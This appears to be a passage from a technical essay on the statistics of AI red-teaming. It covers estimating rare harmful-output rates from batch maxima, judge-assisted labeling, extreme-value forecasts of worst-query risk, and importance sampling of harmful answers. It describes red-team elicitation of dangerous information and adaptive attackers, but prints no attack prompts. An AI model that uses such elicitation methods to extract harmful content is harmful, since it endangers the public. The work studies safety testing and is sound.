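With the judge that ranks a harmful output first in only 70% of the batches that contain one, and a true rate of 2%, the root formula converges to about 1.4%. The two-part estimate averages 2%, with a standard error of 0.62 points. It also averages 2%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, in the earlier case where each batch repeats one request and 10% of requests fail a fifth of the time. The root formula gave 0.93% in that case. Under adaptive search, the two-part estimate measures the harmful-output rate among the candidates the program produced, not the rate of the generator it started with.

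The extra labels can also reveal ranking errors. If a discarded case is harmful but the case kept from its batch was harmless, the ranker made an error, however small the sample.

But if the ranking is no better than chance, the standard error rises to 0.90 points, higher than the 0.70 points the tester would get by labeling 400 candidates at random.

The table shows how the estimate steadies as *r* grows, assuming perfect ranking.

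| Extra labels per batch | Total labels | Weight of each harmful case found | Effect of one find on the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9 | 0.45 points | 0.42 points |
| 2 | 600 | 4.5 | 0.23 points | 0.37 points |
| 3 | 800 | 3 | 0.15 points | 0.35 points |
| 9 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05 points | 0.32 points |

If the tester can still choose the number of batches, more extra labels per batch mean fewer batches for the same budget. When harm is rare, the variance of the estimate is roughly

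[*a* + (*k* − 1) · *b*/*r*] / (*n* · *k*²)

where *a* is the average number of harmful kept cases per batch and *b* is the average number of harmful discarded ones. With a fixed number of labels, *n* is proportional to 1/(1 + *r*), and the variance is smallest at

*r* = √((*k* − 1) · *b*/*a*)

In the running example this is 0.94, so one extra label per batch is about right. For the judge that loses 30% of harmful batches, it is 2.25. A tester who doesn't know how good the ranking is could start with two per batch.

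This is a case of Neyman allocation, a rule for dividing a survey's sample between groups to reach a given precision with the fewest observations. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a Statistics Canada history of the field, Neyman published the rule in 1934, and Tchuprow had derived it about ten years earlier in a paper that was discovered only afterward.

### The principle behind the weights

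The two-part estimator is a special case of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which estimates a population total by dividing each observed value by its inclusion probability and adding up the results. A candidate's inclusion probability, *π*, is the probability that the design selects it for labeling. Here *π* is 1 for a kept case and *r*/(*k* − 1) for any other. A harmful candidate with a one-in-nine chance of selection therefore counts as nine, because on average eight like it went unlabeled for each one selected. Horvitz and Thompson published the estimator in 1952, and Narain had proposed it in 1951.

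The estimate is unbiased because a candidate with value *y* contributes *y*/*π* with probability *π* and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is *y*. As *Unequal probability sampling* notes, the inclusion probabilities must add up to the expected sample size, so summing them is a useful way to check a log. In the example, the sum is 200 × 1 + 1,800 × 1/9 = 400.

The method fails if any candidate's inclusion probability is zero. In an ordinary red-teaming log, this is true of every discarded candidate once the batches are formed and scored, and no weight can correct for it.

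Survey statisticians face a similar problem when people don't return mailed questionnaires. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed interviewing a random subsample of the nonrespondents and weighting each interview to represent several of them. Canada used this method when it replaced its compulsory long-form census with a voluntary survey. The people who reply by mail correspond to the worst cases kept from each batch, and the interviews correspond to the extra labels on discarded cases.

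Inclusion probabilities can differ among the discarded candidates. Suppose the tester divides the 200 extra labels unevenly, with four in each of the 38 failing batches and one in each of 48 clean batches picked at random. If the ranking is perfect, the standard error falls from 0.42 points to 0.34. But because clean batches are now sampled less heavily, a harmful candidate found in one would have a weight of about 30 and would raise the estimate by 1.5 points.

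*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates, every day, the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The program samples items with a probability that rises with their number of views and their risk score from a safety model, then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that probability. It never uses the risk score as a label. Sampling with the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

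Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues found that selecting in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violating items with low scores then had very large weights. When the score became less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed practically unbiased.

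To monitor this, they report Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 400 labels in the running example, it is 2,000²/16,400, or 244. This figure is right if the judge's ranking is worthless, but too low if the judge ranks well, because most harmful cases then have a weight of 1.

### Batches of random size

A tester can also build in some unselected data from the start by varying the batch size at random. In randomized nomination sampling, the tester draws each batch's size from a chosen probability distribution, generates that many candidates, and keeps either the highest or the lowest. Keeping only the highest gives maxima nomination with random batch sizes. If a share *ρ*₁ of the batches have size one, about *ρ*₁ of the kept cases are ordinary random draws, which ranking errors cannot affect.

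Jafari Jozani and Johnson (2012) introduced the design in *Randomized nomination sampling for finite populations* and derived its inclusion probabilities. They found that keeping only maxima is not generally the best choice when the population is finite. One drawback is that the nine lowest-ranked members of a fixed pool can never be the maximum of a batch of ten drawn without replacement, so their inclusion probability is zero. Batches of one remove this problem. Nourmohammadi later proposed a way to estimate the probabilities of ranking errors.

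In the likelihood, a kept maximum with score *y* contributes the density derived earlier, *k* · *f*(*y*) · *F*(*y*)^(*k* − 1). A kept minimum contributes the same expression with 1 − *F*(*y*) in place of *F*(*y*). When outputs are labeled only as harmful or harmless, a minimum is harmful only if every output in its batch is harmful. This happens with probability *p*^*k*, so minima are almost useless for measuring rare harm.

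Nourmohammadi and colleagues calculated how random batch sizes affect precision when the scores follow an exponential distribution. For a batch of size *k*, let *A* be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* and *B* the sum 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*k*². The variance of their estimate of the mean, as a share of the variance under simple random sampling, is the average of *B* divided by the square of the average of *A*. This ratio is below 1 whenever some batches have more than one member. One mixture they studied has 40% of batches of size one, 30% of size two, 20% of size three and 10% of size four. By this formula, each kept case in that mixture gives as much precision as about 1.7 randomly sampled cases, compared with 3.0 if every batch had four members.

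The gain depends on the distribution. For another family of distributions, Nourmohammadi and colleagues show that their maximum-likelihood estimate from maxima is exactly as precise as one from random draws, and that an estimate from minima is more precise.

Batches of one are a weak safeguard when auditing a red team. If 40 of 200 kept cases come from such batches and 2% of candidates are harmful, the tester should expect 0.8 harmful cases among the 40. A rate estimated from those 40 alone has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a judge that discards every harmful case in 30% of the batches that contain any. The likelihood for all 200 cases still assumes that the judge ranks cases correctly in the larger batches.

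### Machine scores for all, human labels for a few

The two-part estimator ignores the scores of the discarded candidates. Prediction-powered inference uses them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a large set of machine predictions and a small random sample that also has trusted labels. Their estimate of an average is

average prediction − average of (prediction − label) in the labeled sample

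The second term, called the rectifier, measures the machine judge's error and removes its bias. The formula doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Survey statisticians have long used it under the name "difference estimator".

Suppose a judge flags 5% of 1,800 candidates, and humans label another 200 chosen at random. The judge flags 10 of those 200, and the humans find that 4 of the 10 are harmful and that none of the other 190 are. The judge therefore has 6 false positives, so the rectifier is 6/200, or 3%, and the estimated harmful rate is 5% − 3% = 2%.

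The human labels alone also give 4/200, or 2%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 points when the judge is included. When harm is rare, a judge with many false alarms adds more noise than information. Multiplying the judge's predictions by the factor *λ* that minimizes the variance reduces this noise. Here *λ* is about 0.36, and the standard error drops to 0.8 points.

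With the best *λ*, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the machine's scores and the human ones, provided that the unlabeled set is much larger than the labeled one. For example, a squared correlation of 0.4 means about 40% fewer human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi derive this in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) for comparisons between translation systems, where the scores are differences between two systems' outputs.

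For yes-or-no labels, the squared correlation can be calculated from the judge's error rates and the failure rate. At a 2% failure rate, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would reduce the number of labels needed by about 57%. A judge that is wrong 13% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, like some of those audited earlier, would reduce it by only 9%.

Savings can be small even with a recent model as judge. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the predictions matched people's choices 68.34% of the time. If both outcomes are about equally common and the errors are symmetrical, that level of agreement corresponds to a saving of around 13%.

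In a setting closer to red-teaming, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates how often an old model, Alpaca-7B, gives unsafe answers. A Llama 3.3 model judged all the answers, and humans labeled a small share. The paper's method, which restricts the judge's error rates to ranges learned from the human labels, had about 9% lower mean squared error than the leading alternatives, including a tuned version of prediction-powered inference. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence increased that reduction to more than 30% when labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias, which doesn't shrink with more data if the ranges are wrong. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from a wrong range for the judge's false-alarm rate.

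The labeled sample in the basic method has to be random. If humans label only the nominated maxima, the rectifier measures the judge's errors on top-scoring outputs and says little about the rest. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use a version that allows unequal probabilities. Each candidate contributes

prediction + (label − prediction)/*π*

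if it has a trusted label, and just its prediction if not. This is the Horvitz–Thompson principle applied to the judge's errors. Setting every prediction to zero gives the two-part estimator back. Better predictions would make that estimator less jumpy, but only if they separate harmful from harmless candidates within the discarded group.

Their paper also shows how many candidates to label when the choice is random. Let *v* be the variance of the trusted labels, *e* the judge's mean squared error, and *c* the cost of a judge's score divided by the cost of a human label. The best share to label is

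√(*c* · *e*/(*v* − *e*))

If 2% of outputs are harmful, the judge is wrong on 0.5% of all outputs, and a human label costs 100 times as much as a score, humans should label about 6% of the outputs. The mean squared error is then about a third of what human labels alone would give for the same money. If *e* is larger than *v*/(1 + *c*), the judge doesn't help in this version of the method, which has no *λ*, and humans should label everything. This was the case in the example with 200 labels, where *e* was 0.03 and *v* was 0.02.

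Sending humans the cases where the judge seems least certain can work well, but *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows an example in which it did worse than uniform random labeling because the uncertainty scores were poor. Rare events make matters worse. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports confidence intervals that contained the true value far less often than they should have on one such dataset, and attributes this to the difficulty of adaptive labeling on a limited budget. The running example has the same problem on a small scale, because its standard error of 0.28 points was calculated when the tester had found nothing.

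### What an auditor should log

None of these methods works without records made during the test.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Batch size *k*, before and after filtering | The root formula and the weight (*k* − 1)/*r* |
| Every candidate's score, and the version of the judge | Prediction-powered estimates, detecting ties, and comparing batch sizes |
| The generator's model, instructions and settings | Stating which population the rate describes |
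| The round | Separating the starting rate from the rates of later rounds |
| The stopping rule and the number of attempts made | Choosing between the root formula and successes divided by attempts |
| The random seed and selection probabilities for extra labels | Repeating the draw and checking the weights |

Scores take up little space, but full conversations may not. If the software has to delete most candidates, it should draw the extra cases before deleting the rest and keep their text. Keeping one extra case per batch only doubles the storage needed for the maxima.

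The seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and anyone who has it can reproduce the generator's choices. With the seed and the list of candidates, an auditor can confirm that the labeled extras are the ones the draw selected. The tester should fix the seed before seeing any scores or labels, because someone who can try several seeds can keep one that selects no harmful cases. In the running example, with four harmful candidates hidden, the first seed would miss all four 62% of the time.

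Pinterest's system stores the sampled items with their weights and the versions of the labeling model, prompt and policy. When the company updates the risk model, it computes the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error, because changing the scores should affect only the precision of the estimate. A red team that replaces its ranking judge could check the two-part estimate in the same way. It would rank the stored batches again with the new judge, then label the new maxima and a fresh set of extras.

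## From a failure rate to the worst case

A developer about to serve millions of requests may want to know how dangerous the worst of them will be, which depends on how many there are as well as on the failure rate. The rule behind the root formula gives the answer when the tester runs it forwards. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that one request scores *t* or less, the probability that none of *n* independent requests scores above *t* is

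*F*(*t*)^*n*

If the score is the per-request failure probability *θ*, the highest among the *n* requests is the worst-query risk that Jones and colleagues forecast.

Suppose one request in 10,000 scores above *t*. Among 100,000 requests, the chance that none does is about 0.005%. If the share is one in a million, the chance is 90%. These cases are hard to distinguish with a test of 1,000 requests, because the chance that none scores above *t* is 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

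A tester with nominated maxima can use *G* directly, without taking a root. Since *G* = *F*^*k*, the formula becomes *G*(*t*)^(*n*/*k*). For example, with batches of ten, the worst of 100,000 candidates is also the worst of the 10,000 batch maxima. This step requires the same conditions as the root formula. Like the staircase estimate, it assigns zero probability to any score above the highest one kept, however many requests follow.

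### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory fills this gap with an assumption about the shape of the tail. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, call it "the art of extrapolation". Its central result concerns the maximum of a large batch. If the distribution of the maximum settles into a stable shape as the batch grows, after suitable shifting and scaling, that shape must be

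exp(−(1 + *γx*)^(−1/*γ*))

The number *γ* describes the tail. A positive *γ* means extreme scores thin out slowly, and a negative one means scores have an upper limit. At *γ* = 0 the formula becomes exp(−*e*^(−*x*)), the Gumbel distribution, which suits tails that fall off roughly exponentially.

Whereas the *k*th root is exact for batches of any size, the extreme-value formula is only an approximation and needs large ones. In return, it extends past the highest score seen. Ferreira and de Haan (2015), in *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory*, study how to fit it when the data consist of maxima, as in old records that preserve only each year's highest flood. Once the tester has estimated a location *b*, a scale *a* and the shape *γ* from the kept scores, the score that a small share *p* of candidates exceeds is approximately

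*b* + *a* · [(*kp*)^(−*γ*) − 1] / *γ*

The batch size enters through the product *kp*, because a very high score is about *k* times as common among the maxima as among the candidates.

The other standard method fits a tail distribution to every observation above a high threshold. It can use several high scores from the same batch, whereas the maxima method keeps only the highest. Ferreira and de Haan nevertheless found that, for the same number of observations, estimates from maxima vary less, though they are usually more biased. Bücher and Zhou conclude that neither method is better in general.

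They also discuss data in which extreme values cluster. The batch maxima still predict the maxima of future batches, but estimating how high single observations go also requires the extremal index, which measures the clustering. A red team whose batches contain near-copies can therefore use its log to forecast results for more batches of the same kind. To forecast results for separate requests, it would also need the effective batch size.

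### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues apply extreme value theory to the elicitation probability *θ*, which they first convert to an elicitation score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *θ*)

This spreads out small probabilities. A *θ* of 0.01% becomes −2.2, 1% becomes −1.5 and 10% becomes −0.8. If the maxima of *ψ* approach a Gumbel distribution, the share of requests scoring above *ψ*, written *S*(*ψ*), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when *ψ* is high:

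log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The tester measures *θ* for a few hundred requests, fits this line to the ten highest scores, and finds the *ψ* at which *S* equals 1/*n*. Converting that *ψ* back to a probability gives the forecast for *n* requests.

Suppose the line gives a *θ* of 0.01% for the one-in-100 request and 1% for the one-in-1,000 request. Each tenfold increase in requests then halves −log *θ*, which means taking the square root of *θ*, so the forecast is 10% for 10,000 requests and 32% for 100,000. If the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 requests succeeds one time in a hundred, we would therefore expect some prompt among 100,000 to succeed about one time in three.

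Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape partly by an analogy with how a language model's training loss falls as computing power grows. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the method has to be judged by how well it forecasts. They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten elicitation scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all of them.

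The Gumbel forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than one order must have missed by more than three on average. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and in a safety test an underestimate is usually more harmful than an overestimate.

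In most of these tests, *θ* was the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing the dangerous information. This probability can be calculated without sampling responses, but it excludes every other way of giving the same answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When every *θ* in the test set was below 50% but a later query exceeded 50%, the forecast also exceeded 50% in three-quarters of cases.

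The forecasts were also tested as a way to plan red-teaming. A red team with a fixed budget might, for example, have to choose between generating 50,000 queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Across 223 settings, the forecasts correctly identified the model that would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time, so the gain was small. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

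Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts in this test tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found a cause in the usual fitting method, which treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. On a logarithmic scale, its average rarity is closer to one in 1,800, so the fitted line climbs too fast. Even if the true tail is straight, a forecast of the worst case among 100 times as many requests as the test contained will on average match the actual worst case among 460 times as many.

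### Maxima mistaken for random draws

Suppose a red team measures *θ* for every request, keeps only the highest score from each batch of ten, and fits the line to the kept scores as if they were random draws. Jones and colleagues did not test data selected this way, so the size of the resulting error is derived from *G* = *F*^*k*, not from an experiment.

If a share *s* of candidates exceeds some high score, the share of maxima that exceeds it is

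1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* ≈ *ks*

With *k* = 10, the score that marks the top 1% of maxima marks the top 0.1% of candidates. On the logarithmic scale, every point in the far tail moves up by log *k*. The slope *a* stays the same, but the intercept becomes *b* + log *k*. To forecast for *n* requests, the tester solves

*aψ* + *b* + log *k* = −log *n*

which rearranges to *aψ* + *b* = −log(*kn*). The answer is therefore the correct forecast for *kn* requests. The table applies this to the earlier example.

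| Future requests | Correct forecast of the highest *θ* | Forecast from maxima of ten treated as random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 32% | 56% |

The mistake comes from the ranks. In 200 batches of ten, there is an 81% chance that the ten highest scores among the 2,000 candidates all fall in different batches, so the log contains all ten. The tester then has the right scores for the fit but ranks them among 200 instead of 2,000.

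To correct this, the tester can plot the *i*th highest of *m* maxima at a share of 1 − (1 − *i*/(*m* + 1))^(1/*k*) instead of *i*/(*m* + 1). For a large log, reading the uncorrected line at *n*/*k* gives nearly the same result. The uncorrected forecast is right only if *n* counts batches, for example when a developer wants the worst result from 10,000 future batches of ten.

Unlike most of the errors in earlier sections, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. It grows with the batch size, so a model tested in batches of 50 would look worse than an identical model tested in batches of ten. This makes it unreliable as a safety margin. It also adds to the upward bias that Schwarzer and Niekum found. For a forecast 100 times the size of the log, the two errors together would on average give the worst case among 46 times the intended number of requests.

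### Measuring a rare failure

A tail fit needs good estimates of *θ*, which take many samples when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open-weight models. They first took one "greedy" answer to each, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness.

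| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests that never produce a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers more often than Olmo's.

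Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each one to undo the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one, the estimate is

*θ̂* = average of *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. As in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the weight cancels the distortion in how the sample was drawn. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would find nothing harmful 95% of the time.

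Angell and colleagues made their altered models by changing the original's internal activations while it generated text. They used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to get estimates that matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But 10,000 samples are a weak check on very rare failures. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 would give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The paper also reports estimates as low as five in a trillion, which no sample of that size could confirm.

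Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model almost never gives some harmful answer that the original gives. Most runs will miss that answer and return too low an estimate, while an occasional run will find it and give it an enormous weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, add that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the harmful behavior to build the altered model, and these may be hard to find when the behavior is rare. Their method trains the altered model without such examples. They tested it on two small models, using events as rare as one in a billion whose probabilities they could establish independently. For the simplest type of event, at probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble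 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and periodically shift sampling effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

Angell and colleagues list several limits of their work. The tester needs access to the model's weights, which many outside auditors don't have, and the judge can be wrong. The test sets were small and fixed, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

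### From tested wordings to new ones

Angell and colleagues then studied groups of requests by having another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, for a total of 7,725 paraphrases. Rewording could change *θ* by several orders of magnitude. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the most dangerous rewordings. Each of those rewordings was picked as the most dangerous in its batch of 25, so 61% is a poor estimate for a typical paraphrase.

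To predict the risk from unseen wordings, they split the paraphrases at random, using 30% as a test set and 70% as a stand-in for deployment. They estimated *F* as the share of test paraphrases with a *θ* of *t* or less, then calculated 1 − *F*(*t*)^*n*, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests has a *θ* above *t*. They found the predictions reliable at several thresholds.

This test supports the forward formula but not extrapolation, because it doesn't fit a tail. With about 2,300 test paraphrases, the estimate of *F* can't capture anything rarer than one in 2,300. The unseen requests were also similar to the tested ones. If the split was over individual paraphrases, as the description implies, almost all of the 309 original requests had some wordings in the test set. The result shows that the formula can predict risk from new phrasings of familiar requests, which is easier than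 predicting risk from new kinds of request.

### When deployed requests are different

A forecast can be wrong because the test set lacks some kind of request, even if the test set is a fair random sample. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a very effective trick. A test of 1,000 requests would miss it 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten examples. The line through the test scores would then describe only the other requests, and the quality of its fit wouldn't reveal the problem.

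Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real prompts. They took prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset marked as toxic, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They then used 44 prompts at a time to forecast the highest probability in larger sets. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. But 44 prompts is a very small test, and with 5,000 prompts the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores they examined. So the direction of the error depends on the score and the test set.

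The main objection to worst-case forecasts is that deployed requests don't come from the tested distribution. Users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues accept this objection. They studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they leave the effect of a changing distribution to later work. They propose building test sets from past usage and also monitoring live traffic, where a developer would track the highest elicitation probability and keep updating the forecast with data from current users. Angell and colleagues likewise suggest modeling how real users write and respond over several turns, but they have not tested this.

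Monitoring works well against gradual change but less well against an attacker who finds a new method between two updates, and the worst case can depend almost entirely on a few such people. Suppose attackers send 100 of 100,000 requests, and one attack in 20 exceeds a dangerous threshold, compared with one ordinary request in a million. The ordinary requests alone would have about a 10% chance of including one above the threshold. Adding the attacks raises that chance to more than 99%. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one attack, and about 95% of such samples would contain nothing above the threshold.

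Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the test and deployment distributions can be very close by common measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart once the deployment is large enough. They propose training the model so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. In an experiment where the model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and it worked about as well when the test prompts were milder than the deployed ones. But the training needed examples of the deployed prompts, which a developer won't have for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

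A developer can limit the problem by forecasting ordinary use and attacks separately. For ordinary use, fitting a tail to recent traffic is reasonable if the forecast doesn't extend too far beyond the sample. Adaptive attacks are not independent draws, so neither *F*^*n* nor the fitted line applies to them. The developer instead needs red teams that adapt as real attackers would.
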